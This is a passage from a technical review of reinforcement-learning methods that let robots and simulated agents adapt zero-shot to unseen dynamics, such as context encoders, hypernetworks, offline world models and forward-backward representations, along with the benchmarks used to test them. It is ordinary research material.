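In the 2021 trials, the 12 kg robot crossed sand, mud, tall grass and a dirt pile without failing, despite never having trained on sinking ground or vegetation. It succeeded in 90% of runs over oily plastic with plastic covers on its feet, in 80% over piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% down the steps of a hiking trail. It also carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although it had trained with at most 6 kg. Without the adaptation module, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kg but did not move forward. The indoor tests had only five trials each, so their success rates are rough.

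About two seconds into one run on the oily plastic, the robot began to slip, and two of the eight numbers in ẑ changed. The robot returned to roughly its old rhythm with slightly more torque at the knee, and ẑ kept its new values for as long as the floor was slippery.

A larger simulation test compared the method with several alternatives. The parameters ranged slightly beyond their training values and changed about once a second.

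| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Receives the true z | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation without an estimate | 62.4% |
| Estimates the physical parameters directly | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation without the adaptation module | 52.1% |

Direct estimation did worse than no estimation at all. One likely reason is that different parameters can have the same effect on the robot's movement, so the history doesn't contain enough information to estimate each one. The vector z does not need to distinguish between them if the same action is right in both cases.

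### Training the whole policy end to end

A recurrent network can also learn to adapt without a separate encoder or named parameters, as can a transformer, which processes a long stretch of history at once. The policy receives the history, and reinforcement learning adjusts all its weights to increase the return. The OpenAI robot hand and LocoFormer, both described earlier, learned to adapt this way.

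End-to-end policies are hard to train because the return is a weak training signal. An adaptation module is given the correct answer for every history during training, but an end-to-end policy has to learn from rewards alone which details of its past are useful. When Kumar and colleagues fed the 50-step history directly into the policy, the robot walked unnaturally and did poorly in simulation, and its onboard computer could run the network only ten times a second.

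That result no longer reflects what end-to-end training can do, since Liu and colleagues also ran LocoFormer successfully on real robots. Privileged training may still take less computation. Kumar and colleagues trained both their networks in about 27 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

### SPARC: one training stage instead of two

With Rapid Motor Adaptation, researchers must decide when to freeze the first policy, and the adaptation module then learns to match that version. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) train both networks at once. An expert policy learns from the true context, while a history network learns to match the output of the expert's context encoder, which keeps changing. A second policy, the adapter, copies the rest of the expert's weights but uses the history network in place of the context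 encoder. The adapter collects all the experience and is the policy they deploy.

They tested the method in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their mass, dimensions, drive type and other features were, then trained on the 400 most ordinary cars and tested on the other 100, which included a racing kart and a heavy pickup truck. The table gives the share of test cars that completed a lap on each of three tracks, averaged over three training runs.

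| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% |
| History, trained end to end | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
| SPARC | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| True context | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% |

SPARC completed laps with about three more cars than the memoryless policy on Grand Valley and seven more on the Nürburgring. On the rallycross track, the memoryless policy finished with every car and was slightly faster than SPARC. Inferring the context therefore helped modestly overall, perhaps because the policy receives so much information from the game at each step that it can correct its driving without identifying the car.

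SPARC had the best average lap time on Grand Valley among the policies that did not see the context, and it practically tied with the end-to-end policy on the Nürburgring. Its advantage over Rapid Motor Adaptation was largest on the Nürburgring, the longest track. Grooten and colleagues suspect that matching a single frozen encoder makes the adaptation module overfit to some contexts.

A more controlled test varied the engine power and mass of one car, from 75% to 125% of the normal values in training and from 50% to 150% in testing. SPARC finished in 99.9% of the settings outside the training range and Rapid Motor Adaptation in 99.2%, with most of the trouble in light cars with powerful engines. Even the memoryless policy finished in 98.8%.

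### When the true context is a worse input

The policy with the true context did worse than the memoryless one on two of the three tracks. Yu and colleagues had seen something similar with a policy trained to swing up poles of 0.2 to 0.8 metres and tested on poles of up to 1.4 metres, with heavier weights attached. It did significantly better with φ's estimates as input than with the true values.

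They suggest that the changing estimates made the policy switch between learned behaviours. Another, simpler reason may be that an estimator trained on shorter poles will often return a length the policy was trained on, whereas a network that receives a length larger than any in training can produce almost any action.

A list of true parameters can also be incomplete. After an update changed the physics of Gran Turismo, Grooten and colleagues tested their old policies on the new version. The true context described the car but not the new physics. The policy given this context failed to finish with about 10% of the unusual cars, while SPARC failed with fewer than 5%.

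A policy that is given the true context is therefore not a reliable upper limit on return outside the training range. Researchers often treat its return as the best attainable, so a method can appear to have almost no regret simply because the reference policy performs poorly.

### Contexts that reverse an action

Some changes of context require the opposite action. Suppose a motor has to push a cart back to the centre of a track, and its wiring may be reversed. If x is the cart's position and c is 1 for normal wiring and −1 for reversed wiring, a suitable force is

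u = −k · c · x, where k is a positive constant.

If the encoder is uncertain and outputs c = 0, halfway between the two context values, the force is zero. The formula also multiplies the context by the state. A network that takes c as an extra input combines c and x by addition in its first layer, so it needs later layers to compute their product.

Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, make this multiplication part of the design. A recurrent encoder turns recent transitions into a vector z of eight numbers. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, turns z into weights ω for a small module called an adapter. If x now stands for the features that the policy has computed from the state, the adapter changes them to

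x + g(x; ω).

Because ω depends on the context, the adapter can multiply the features by one matrix under normal wiring and by its negative under reversed wiring. The researchers prove that such adapters can exactly represent some functions that a standard network with the context as an extra input cannot.

The same adapter weights also go into the critic and into a model that predicts the next state. Only the prediction error trains the encoder and the hypernetwork. The policy therefore has to use a context description that is accurate about the dynamics and that a noisy reward signal cannot distort.

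Some of the benchmark's tasks reverse or swap the controls, while others make ordinary changes, such as to gravity or friction. On held-out contexts, the method scored 58.1% higher than domain randomisation, 11.5% higher than a policy that received the true context as an extra input, and 4.6% higher than the Decision Adapter, an earlier hypernetwork method that also received the true context. The next table shows results for the two kinds of task separately, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over training and test contexts.

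| Method | Sees the context | One behaviour can suit all contexts | Contexts need different behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, memoryless | No | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Recurrent policy trained end to end | No | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Context as an extra input | Yes | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter | Yes | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Shared hypernetwork | No | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Most of the 58.1% comes from tasks where a memoryless policy cannot do well, however it is trained. An ordinary recurrent policy closes most of that gap, and on a simulated hopper it scored higher than the shared hypernetwork (3,924 against 3,258), though it had many more parameters than the other networks. The shared hypernetwork also scored higher than the true-context policies despite having less information, which is better evidence for its design.

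The encoder in the full method also retained less information about the context than the encoders in simpler versions, but the full method achieved higher returns. In a task with unknown mass and possibly reversed controls, the encoder's outputs for different masses largely overlapped, while its outputs for normal and reversed controls remained separate. Mass had little effect on the best action in this task, so the encoder could discard it.

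### Doing without named parameters

Rapid Motor Adaptation and SPARC still depend on a list of parameters chosen before training. In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu and colleagues argue that such a list is never complete and can separate cases that belong together. For example, a heavier load and more friction can both appear as resistance to movement.

Their encoder turns 50 steps of history into three to five numbers, which help a second network predict the next state. A contrastive loss also compares pieces of history with one another. If pieces i and j come from the same context, the loss is

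−log( exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) / λ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ) / λ) ), with the sum over all pieces k other than i.

Here sim measures how similar two encoder outputs are, and λ is a constant. The loss is small when pieces from the same context have similar outputs and pieces from different contexts do not. Training requires knowing which pieces share a context, but not that context's mass or friction.

The researchers bound the method's regret in the new dynamics. The bound rises with the encoder's Lipschitz constant, which measures how far the encoder's average output can move when the distribution of histories changes by a given amount. They also prove that, if similar contexts produce overlapping histories, reducing part of the contrastive loss limits this constant. An encoder with a small constant gives similar outputs for similar dynamics, so the policy's behaviour does not change abruptly between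 them.

As a guarantee, the bound is very loose. One of its terms is

2γ · R · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward and ε is the largest total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the next state. With γ = 0.99, this term is 19,800 · R · ε, but no return can exceed 100 · R. In a simulator without randomness, ε is 1 as soon as the next state differs at all, even by a millimetre. Sodhani and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021 by using a distance that is small when the next states are close together. They proved that the best attainable returns in two contexts differ by at most the distance between the contexts divided by 1 − γ. Their result does not bound the regret of a trained policy, however.

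Smoothness alone was also not enough in practice. When Xu and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with a direct restriction on the encoder's weights, the estimated Lipschitz constant fell from 7.8 to 3.3, but the return on Ant with 2.2 times the normal joint damping also fell, from 4,789 to 2,612. They conclude that the encoder also has to keep different contexts apart.

Within the training range, the contrastive method scored 4,884 on Walker2d, compared with 3,194 for Rapid Motor Adaptation. On HalfCheetah it scored lower, 5,799 compared with 6,636, perhaps because running fast requires abrupt reactions that a smooth encoder weakens. In another test, an encoder trained with varying mass but constant damping still produced outputs that followed the order of new damping values. The outputs did not follow the order of a new quantity when it affected the movement much more strongly than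 anything in training.

Estimating named parameters can still work well when there are only a few. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) builds on DreamerV2, which trains its policy inside a learned world model. It adds a recurrent network that estimates the hidden parameters, and feeds the estimates to the world model, the policy and the critic. On five simulated tasks with one or two hidden parameters each, the average score rose from 473 to 669 (41%). The estimates came within 5% of the true values after a few steps.

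In two of the five tasks, the hidden parameter also determined where the goal was. On the other three, where it affected only the dynamics, the method averaged 706, compared with 625 for SAC without any estimates. Explicit estimation seems practical for one or two quantities with distinct effects, but it did poorly with the 17 parameters of the walking robot.

### Too little evidence before a mistake

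At the start of an episode, the encoder has no history from which to infer the dynamics. SPARC fills the missing history with zeros, and Rapid Motor Adaptation needs half a second to fill its window. On the oily plastic, the encoder could infer the change from the slip, and the robot had time to recover, but it sometimes fell after a sudden drop on the stairs. Kumar and colleagues recommend adding a camera so that the robot can detect a step before it puts a foot there.

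UP-OSI reacts sooner because it uses only three past steps, but a history that short is more likely to mislead when measurements are noisy. In one of PrivilegedDreamer's tasks, a paddle throws a ball of unknown mass into a goal, and the policy has only a few steps to estimate the mass. SAC scored 946 on this task and PrivilegedDreamer 789. Byrd and colleagues suspect that PrivilegedDreamer scored lower because its errors in predicting the ball's flight accumulated, a problem SAC avoids because it does not predict the flight.

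Privileged training also keeps policies from learning to probe the dynamics. The policies in UP-OSI, Rapid Motor Adaptation and SPARC learn their behaviour with the true context as an input, so they will not learn, for example, to test a floor with a careful step. An end-to-end policy can learn to do this, because a useful test raises its return in training.

### Contexts that look alike until it matters

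Suppose two floors have friction coefficients of 0.3 and 0.8, and a robot's normal gait needs only 0.2. The robot moves identically on both floors, so it cannot tell them apart, however long its memory is. If it then brakes hard enough to need 0.5, it slips on the first floor and stops on the second.

An encoder cannot recover information that the history does not contain, but its output still affects how the policy acts until that information arrives. Training the encoder on squared error favours the probability-weighted average of the possible vectors. For two equally likely floors, this average is the midpoint between their vectors, so the policy acts as if it were on a floor that may not exist. If a motor is equally likely to be normal or reversed, the midpoint may lead the policy to apply no force.

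UP-OSI, Rapid Motor Adaptation and SPARC also give the policy a single estimate without a measure of its uncertainty. The policy therefore cannot distinguish a floor known to have average friction from one whose friction could be either very low or very high, although only the second needs testing. An end-to-end policy can keep both possibilities in memory. The shared hypernetwork separates incompatible contexts once there is evidence, but a short, noisy history can still lead it to select the wrong context.

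Merging two contexts is harmless only if the same actions are right in both. If the encoder maps a heavy load and a stiff joint to the same vector, the policy may work on flat ground but fail on a slope, where the load also pulls the robot downhill. Training has to include such situations for the encoder to learn the difference.

### Unfamiliar histories

UP-OSI and Rapid Motor Adaptation deal with unfamiliar histories by training the estimator on runs that contain its own mistakes. SPARC does the same by letting the adapter drive during training. The longer version of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) reports that when the expert drove during training instead, the share of unusual cars that finished fell from 89.0% to 85.4% on the Nürburgring but stayed the same on the other two tracks.

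Other methods make the networks less dependent on any single input. Benad and colleagues randomly blank out states, actions and state changes in the encoder's input during training. Xu and colleagues randomly set a tenth of the encoder's outputs to zero, so that the policy can still work when some of them are wrong.

These measures mainly help with errors in familiar contexts. A broken joint is different because no setting of mass, damping, friction or motor strength reproduces it exactly. Xu and colleagues disabled one motor after 200 steps and counted only the reward after that. On Walker2d, their contrastive method scored 952 and Rapid Motor Adaptation scored 292. They think the encoder treated the dead joint like one with extreme resistance, which was close enough to be useful. But on HalfCheetah, Rapid Motor Adaptation did better (2,862 against 2,071). On Ant, ordinary domain randomisation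 scored 1,533, against 1,003 for the contrastive method and 72 for Rapid Motor Adaptation. A policy that ignores the history can be safer when the encoder's output is badly wrong.

### A context that changes mid-episode

After a sudden change in dynamics, the encoder's window contains evidence from both the old and new contexts, and the encoder's estimate may fit neither. A fixed window limits how long this lasts. In Rapid Motor Adaptation, for example, the window contains only new evidence after half a second. A recurrent network has no such limit and has to learn when to discard old evidence.

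Kumar and colleagues also prepared the policy for changing dynamics by resampling the context during training, on average every 2.5 seconds. When they threw a 5 kg sack onto the walking robot's back, its body dipped, its estimate of the dynamics changed, and it regained its height.

Xu and colleagues rescaled the physical parameters by up to 10% every 200 steps. On Ant, their method scored 3,462 and Rapid Motor Adaptation scored 623. With constant, normal dynamics, the scores were already 4,804 and 1,033, so the changes don't explain most of the difference. The changes reduced their method's return by 28% and Rapid Motor Adaptation's by 40%. On Walker2d, neither method lost more than 2%.

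A shorter window should help after a sudden change, but it also gives the encoder less evidence. On Ant with repeated changes, windows of 10, 50 and 70 steps gave returns of 1,688, 3,462 and 2,129. With a disabled motor, the best of four window lengths was 30 steps on Ant and 70 on Walker2d. In SPARC's wind tests, 50 steps also worked best. These lengths are not universal, because a time step lasts longer in some simulators than in others.

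The shared hypernetwork has not been tested comparably, since the context stayed fixed within each episode of its benchmark. Benad and colleagues expect difficulties when the dynamics change rapidly, because an error in the learned dynamics model also affects the policy's weights.

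## Learning from recorded data instead of a simulator

The encoders in the previous section learned in simulators, where researchers could set the load or friction for every episode. Some systems have no simulator, only recordings of past operation. Offline domain randomisation uses recordings to adjust an existing simulator, but without a simulator the agent has to learn everything from the recordings. It cannot choose its training contexts or try an action to see what happens. It can learn a model of the dynamics and train in that, but Jeen warns that such a model can be badly wrong about situations the recordings do not contain.

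### Augmented World Models

In *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment*, Ball, Lu and colleagues (2021) study the particularly hard case where all the recordings come from one context. They report that new dynamics can cut the performance of earlier offline methods by up to 90%. Their main example is MOPO, which trains several networks to predict the next state and the reward, then trains a policy inside these predictions. MOPO lowers the reward where the networks are uncertain, so the policy stays close to what the recordings cover. When the researchers scaled HalfCheetah's mass and joint damping by factors from 0.25 to 1.75, MOPO's return fell below 1,000 for many combinations, and the robot barely moved forward.

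Their own method distorts the learned model's predictions to imitate other dynamics. If the model predicts a move from state s to state s′, the policy trains on

s′_new = s + z ⊙ (s′ − s),

where z contains one random factor for each number in the state, and ⊙ multiplies them one by one. Suppose the model predicts that an action will raise the robot's speed from 1.0 to 1.4 metres per second. With a factor of 0.5, the new speed is 1.2, as if the robot were twice as heavy.

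The policy receives z as an input during training, but z is unknown in a new environment, so the agent estimates it while acting. At every step, the agent fits a linear model to the state changes it has seen so far in the episode. It estimates z by dividing the change this model predicts by the change the original world model predicts. The linear model became accurate in fewer than 100 steps. The method counts as zero-shot because all the data for the linear model come from the scored episode.

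The table gives average returns over 49 combinations of mass and damping for HalfCheetah and 25 for Walker2d. The recordings came from policies of different skill.

| Recordings | HalfCheetah, MOPO | HalfCheetah, augmented | Walker2d, MOPO | Walker2d, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,303 | 2,818 | 569 | 706 |
| Mixed | 3,447 | 3,948 | 946 | 1,317 |
| Medium | 2,954 | 2,967 | 1,477 | 1,614 |
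| Medium and expert | 1,590 | 2,885 | 1,062 | 2,521 |

The method did better in all eight comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Most of the benefit seems to come from the distorted training rather than from estimating z. On HalfCheetah with mixed recordings, the estimate added only about 80 points on average. It helped more when the dynamics changed mid-run. When HalfCheetah became lighter and its damping dropped after 500 steps, the MOPO policy kept applying the same force and fell forward, while the augmented policy did worse at first and then ran faster than before.

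Scaling can imitate only some changes. If the learned model predicts no movement, multiplying by z still gives no movement, so no value of z can reproduce a wind that pushes a standing robot sideways. The method still raised the return for Ant with one crippled leg from 1,370 to 1,680. But when Ball and colleagues changed the size of HalfCheetah's limbs, the policy did better with z fixed at 1 than with its own estimates. They suspect that the linear model was too simple or that scaling could not represent the change.

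### Forward-backward representations

Augmented World Models learn a single task from recordings that include its rewards. A behavioural foundation model learns without rewards, so that it can later perform tasks nobody had in mind when the recordings were made. "Zero-shot RL" also refers to this setting, in which the rewards are new but the dynamics stay the same.

Forward-backward representations, a common method of this kind, learn where each behaviour leads. As before, π_z is the policy for task vector z. Let M(s, a, s⁺) be the expected time that the agent will spend in state s⁺ if it takes action a in state s and then follows π_z, with later steps discounted by γ. The method trains two networks, F and B, so that

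M(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) · ρ(s⁺),

where ρ(s⁺) is how often s⁺ occurs in the recordings. F and B both output vectors. The forward vector F describes the future that follows an action, and the backward vector B describes a possible destination. Their product is large if that future often passes through that destination.

To calculate its return for any reward function, the agent multiplies each state's reward by the time it will spend there and adds up the results. F does not depend on the destination, so the reward enters this calculation only through one vector, the average of r(s⁺) · B(s⁺) over the recordings. For a new task, the agent computes this vector, uses it as z and picks the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z.

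### Averaging incompatible futures

F receives the state, the action and the task, but not the context. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) shows what goes wrong when the recordings come from several contexts. In one example, an agent that sees only its own coordinates crosses a grid whose walls have doors that change position between episodes.

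Suppose a door is open in half the recorded layouts and never changes during an episode. In the combined data, a step into the doorway succeeds half the time, so F represents the door as one that sticks and will open after a few tries. If the door is closed, the agent keeps walking into it until time runs out. A route planned with F can also pass through two doors that are never open in the same layout. The robust Bellman equation mixes contexts in a similar way when nature can choose a different context in each state.

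Bobrin and colleagues found that the standard method's policy did try to walk through walls, even in layouts that it had trained on. They also prove a bound on its regret,

regret ≤ 3R · (ε + Δ) / (1 − γ),

where R is the largest reward, Δ is the error from limited data and imperfect training, and ε is the smallest worst-case error that any F and B of the chosen size could achieve over all the contexts. Adding a context can only increase ε or leave it unchanged, although the extra data may reduce Δ. The bound is loose. With γ at 0.99, it exceeds 100R, the largest possible return when rewards are positive, as soon as the total error is above one third.

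### A belief about the dynamics

Bobrin and colleagues' remedy, Belief-FB, gives F a description of the context. A transformer reads a set of transitions from one environment and summarises them in a vector h. It learns by predicting next states using h, so the recordings need no labels for friction or wind. The transformer ignores the order of the transitions because the order carries no information about a fixed context. Only F receives h; giving it to B as well made the results worse.

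A second version, Rotation-FB, also samples task vectors differently during training. The standard method draws z from all directions equally, so policies for different contexts interfere with each other in the same region of the space. Rotation-FB draws z from a cone around h, which gives each kind of dynamics its own region.

The researchers tested both versions in four simulated environments. Four-Rooms and Point Mass are mazes, tested on 20 new layouts. In AntWind, a four-legged robot trains with wind from three quarters of all directions and is tested with wind from the remaining quarter. In Scene, an object-manipulation environment, friction is 0.4–1.0 in training and 0.1–0.3 in the test. Each cell gives the score in training contexts, then in test contexts.

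| Method | Four-Rooms | Point Mass | AntWind | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forward-backward | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 390 / 250 | 0.40 / 0.20 |
| HILP, another foundation model | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.25 | 410 / 410 | 0.50 / 0.30 |
| Given the environment's number | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 780 / 50 | 0.95 / 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.45 | 680 / 550 | 0.60 / 0.45 |
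| Rotation-FB | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 740 / 640 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

In the AntWind test, the standard method scored no better than an agent that acted at random. The policy that received each environment's number did best in training, but its performance collapsed in the test because a new environment's number doesn't indicate which familiar environments it resembles. A vector inferred from movement can capture that resemblance. In AntWind, the vectors for different winds lay almost on a circle, in the order of the wind directions, and the vectors for new winds fell at the positions that matched their directions.

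Only the friction test clearly requires extrapolation. The test mazes are new samples of the same kind, and the new winds combine components seen in training. For example, a south-easterly wind combines an eastward and a southward component, which the robot may have already met in separate winds. When friction fell below the training range, Rotation-FB lost about a fifth of its score and the standard method lost half.

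These results are not zero-shot in the sense used here, because a random policy must explore the new environment before the test. It records a trajectory without rewards, from which the transformer computes h. In the mazes, results were poor when this trajectory was shorter than a full episode. A robot would therefore need a practice run. Bobrin and colleagues concede that in a more complex environment, random exploration may miss the states that reveal the dynamics.

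### Memory in place of a practice run

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) avoids the practice run by giving memory to F, B and the policy. Each has its own recurrent network, which reads the last 32 observations and actions. The memory is empty at the start of the episode, and someone specifies the task by adding rewards to old recordings, so the method needs no data from the new context in advance.

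The researchers recorded simulated robots with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values. They tested the agents trained on these recordings at 1.0 times, between the training values, and at 2.0 times, outside their range. The robots were a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot, each with several tasks. The comparison policy was a standard forward-backward agent trained on recordings from the test dynamics.

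The standard method without memory matched the comparison policy on two of the three robots at 1.0 times, but fell short of it on all three at 2.0 times. The version with memory roughly matched or beat the other methods in every setting. Its advantage was clearest at 2.0 times on the cheetah and the four-legged robot, where it slightly beat the comparison policy.

The good result without memory at 1.0 times is consistent with Bobrin and colleagues' findings because the kinds of change differ. A policy averaged over a light robot and a heavy one suits a robot of roughly normal weight. Doors don't average in this way, since no layout contains a half-open door. The harm from mixing recordings therefore depends on whether one behaviour can serve all the contexts, as it did in Benad and colleagues' benchmark.

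The type of memory also matters. Giving the networks the last four observations and actions lowered the score in five of the six settings. In a separate test with unreliable observations, training collapsed when both F and B used transformers or another recent type of sequence model instead of recurrent networks. Belief-FB may have avoided this problem because its transformer is trained separately and its output goes only to F.

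### Latent context learning

Grigsby and colleagues propose a similar separation that works at every time step. Their method, latent context learning, trains a sequence model to summarise the history so far. The model learns to infer which action the agent took between two consecutive steps and to predict a compact description of the next step. Both tasks are easier for a model that has identified the dynamics. For example, a sideways movement could come from the robot's push or from the wind. The foundation model then treats the summary as part of the state, so its training method does not have to change.

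The first experiment used a grid in which a hidden rule scrambles the cells' labels, so that crossing a boundary seems to move the agent to an unrelated place. A standard foundation model trained on fixed recordings of several such grids learned almost nothing useful. Adding latent context learning restored its ability to adapt, and it did better in new grids as the number of training grids grew. The agents had six episodes to find the reward, so the experiment does not measure first-episode performance.

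The humanoid experiment described earlier used 4.6 hours of recorded human motion for testing. Training varied gravity from 0.8 to 1.2 times normal and added winds of different strengths. The table gives the average error in joint position, where lower is better.

| Training | Inside the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| No variation in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied, no context estimate | 132.7 | 151.6 |
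| Varied, with latent context learning | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Varying the dynamics raised the error inside the training range from 117.2 to 132.7. While getting up from the ground, the humanoid sometimes braced against wind when there was none, and lost its balance. The context estimate removed about 70% of this extra error. Outside the range, it reduced the error by only 4%, and most of the robustness came from varying the dynamics. The humanoid collected its training experience in a simulator, so this experiment does not show that the method would work as well with fixed recordings.

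### What the recordings must cover

The four methods need different things from their recordings and from the new environment.

| Method | Contexts in the recordings | Coverage within each context | Data from the new context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented World Models | One | Enough to learn an accurate model | The scored episode so far |
| Belief-FB and Rotation-FB | 16 to 30 | Nearly every state and action | One exploratory run beforehand |
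| Forward-backward with memory | Two | Broad, from an exploring agent | Last 32 steps of the scored episode |
| Latent context learning | Many | Broad | The history so far |

The benefit of more contexts levels off for Belief-FB. In the mazes, its score rose quickly until it had recordings from about 25 layouts, and further layouts added less than 3%.

Coverage within each context matters because a forward-backward agent tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from its recordings. Part of F's training target is the future that follows the policy's next action. If the recordings lack that action, the target is a guess, and a policy that picks the action with the highest value will favour guesses that are too high. Jeen showed this in a maze by deleting every leftward action from the recordings. The remaining data were enough to reach both goals, but the standard method reached neither.

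The effect is large even when the dynamics never change. On a simulated walking task, the standard method scored 821 with a full set of exploratory recordings and 184 with a sample of 100,000 transitions. A version that lowers the value of unrecorded actions scored 864 with the full set and 446 with the sample. This version could be combined with memory, but Jeen and colleagues have not tested this.

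As in offline domain randomisation, the recordings must also include situations that reveal the context. Jeen and colleagues expect their method to struggle with data from a robot that had little freedom to move.

Training on data from the target dynamics does not always produce the best policy. Given the correct z, an augmented policy trained on data from HalfCheetah's normal dynamics beat one trained directly with 1.5 times the mass and damping for the same number of steps. Ball and colleagues suggest that the easier dynamics had allowed more exploration. Jeen and colleagues similarly attribute their comparison policy's weak results at 2.0 times scaling to the exploring agent's difficulty in reaching many states. The performance of a comparison policy trained on the target's own recordings is therefore not a reliable upper limit.

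All these experiments used simulated robots, and many of the recordings came from agents that explored on purpose. On a real machine, such exploration can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Companies' existing records usually come from controllers doing a routine job, so they contain fewer kinds of behaviour than these methods need.

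## What tests of unseen dynamics measure

Most of the scores in the preceding sections come from simulated machines whose mass, friction or motor strength researchers changed. Such a test needs a simulator with adjustable physics, a rule for dividing contexts into training and test sets, and other policies for comparison. All three affect what a score means. A policy can score well because it inferred the new dynamics or because the test didn't require it to.

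### Simulators with adjustable physics

*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) introduced CARL, a library that adds adjustable contexts to existing tasks such as balancing a pole, walking and driving. The tasks have 145 adjustable quantities in total, 99% of which affect the dynamics. Researchers can set the training and test values of each quantity and decide whether the agent sees it.

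In one experiment, an agent learned to swing up a pendulum under normal physics. The researchers then tested it while multiplying one quantity at a time by factors from 0.1 to 2.2. Changing the range of starting angles made almost no difference, but changing gravity or the pendulum's length often cut the return sharply. Part of this drop may be unavoidable, because even the best policy earns less under some conditions.

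Benjamins and colleagues tested how much poor performance is avoidable by comparing a general agent with specialists. They trained one agent to balance poles of 64 different lengths, without telling it the length, and a separate agent for each length. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average than the specialists and completed about 40% fewer episodes. The specialists could manage most of the lengths, so the main difficulty was handling all of them with one policy.

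*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) presents the Real-World RL suite, which adds changes in physics, delays, noise and faulty sensors to four simulated tasks. The suite has four levels of difficulty; in the pole task, the pole's length varies from 0.9 to 1.1 at the easiest level and from 0.3 to 3.0 at the hardest. Policies trained under normal physics often failed completely when a single parameter changed.

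The experiments with the four levels, however, recorded the return during training, in contexts from the same range, so they show how much the variation slows learning. Kirk and colleagues therefore class the suite as not designed for zero-shot tests but adaptable to them if researchers hold some contexts back. It is the only one of the 55 environments in their survey that varies only the dynamics.

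Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of disturbance. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers over 60 tasks in which researchers can disturb the agent's observations, actions or environment. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 robust and six standard algorithms under 220 changed conditions. They trained each policy with five random seeds, froze its weights and scored it on a scale where 0 roughly matches a random policy and 100 a strong one.

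From the mildest changes to the most severe, both groups' scores fell, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1. For the walking robots, the mildest changes altered gravity, body size or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. These levels measure the distance from normal physics, not from the conditions in a policy's training. Domain randomisation trains an agent on a range of physical values, so a condition that is new to a standard agent may already have been part of that training.

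The comparison also provides little evidence about context inference, because none of the library's methods has a context encoder and only one of the online methods, ATLA-SA, has a recurrent memory. ATLA-SA also trained for about five million steps, while the standard algorithm it builds on trained for two million.

### Controllable factors and generated levels

Kirk and colleagues argue that environments such as Procgen, which build each context from a random seed, limit what a test can show. Researchers can choose how many seeds to train on, but they cannot specify a level that combines two particular features, or check that a combination is new. If the score drops on new levels, they cannot easily trace the drop to one cause.

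Controllable factors, such as a friction coefficient, let researchers vary one quantity while holding the rest constant, and test interpolation, new combinations and extrapolation separately. Kirk and colleagues still see a need for generated content, because nobody can design thousands of varied levels by hand. They recommend environments that generate the details but let researchers control the main factors.

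Two teams can use the same simulator with different splits, and each split may favour a different method, so Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly which split they used.

In a controlled test, Benjamins and colleagues varied the length of a pole and the time between the agent's decisions, using three training sets. In the first, both quantities varied freely. In the second, each varied widely while the other stayed almost constant. In the third, each varied while the other was fixed. Agents trained on the first set did fairly well across the training range and for some distance beyond it. But no agent coped reliably with new combinations or with values far outside the range, whether or not it could see the context.

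When the researchers varied pole length and gravity instead, the agent that could not see the context did much better. They suspect the two effects partly cancel out, so one behaviour suits most contexts. In that case, the agent hardly needs to identify the dynamics, even though the test varies them.

### When the state reveals the context

An agent can also pass a test without memory if the current state already contains evidence about the context. Biedenkapp notes that an agent may observe a context implicitly without being told its value. Benjamins and colleagues point out that a memoryless policy could then be optimal in every context, although they doubt we can rely on this.

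The button game shows how this can happen. In the original version, the agent cannot see its position, and a memoryless policy averages 5 points out of 10. Suppose instead that the agent sees its position, which starts at zero, and presses right at zero or above and left below zero. With normal buttons, it moves right every time and earns 10. With reversed buttons, its first press moves it to −1, where it presses left and returns to zero. This cycle repeats, so it scores on every second step and earns 5.

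| Version | Memoryless policy | Policy with memory | Policy told the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position hidden | 5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Position visible | 7.5 | 9.5 | 10 |

Under this policy, the agent can be below zero only if the buttons are reversed, so its position works as a partial memory. If the game returned it to zero after every press, the position would carry no information, and the average would fall back to 5.

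### Predictive headroom

In October 2026, Smirnov and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much a test leaves for context inference to do. Their measure, predictive headroom, is the information that the hidden context adds about the next state once the current state and action are known:

headroom = E[ log T(s′ | s, a, c) − log Σ P(c′ | s, a) · T(s′ | s, a, c′) ], with the sum over all contexts c′.

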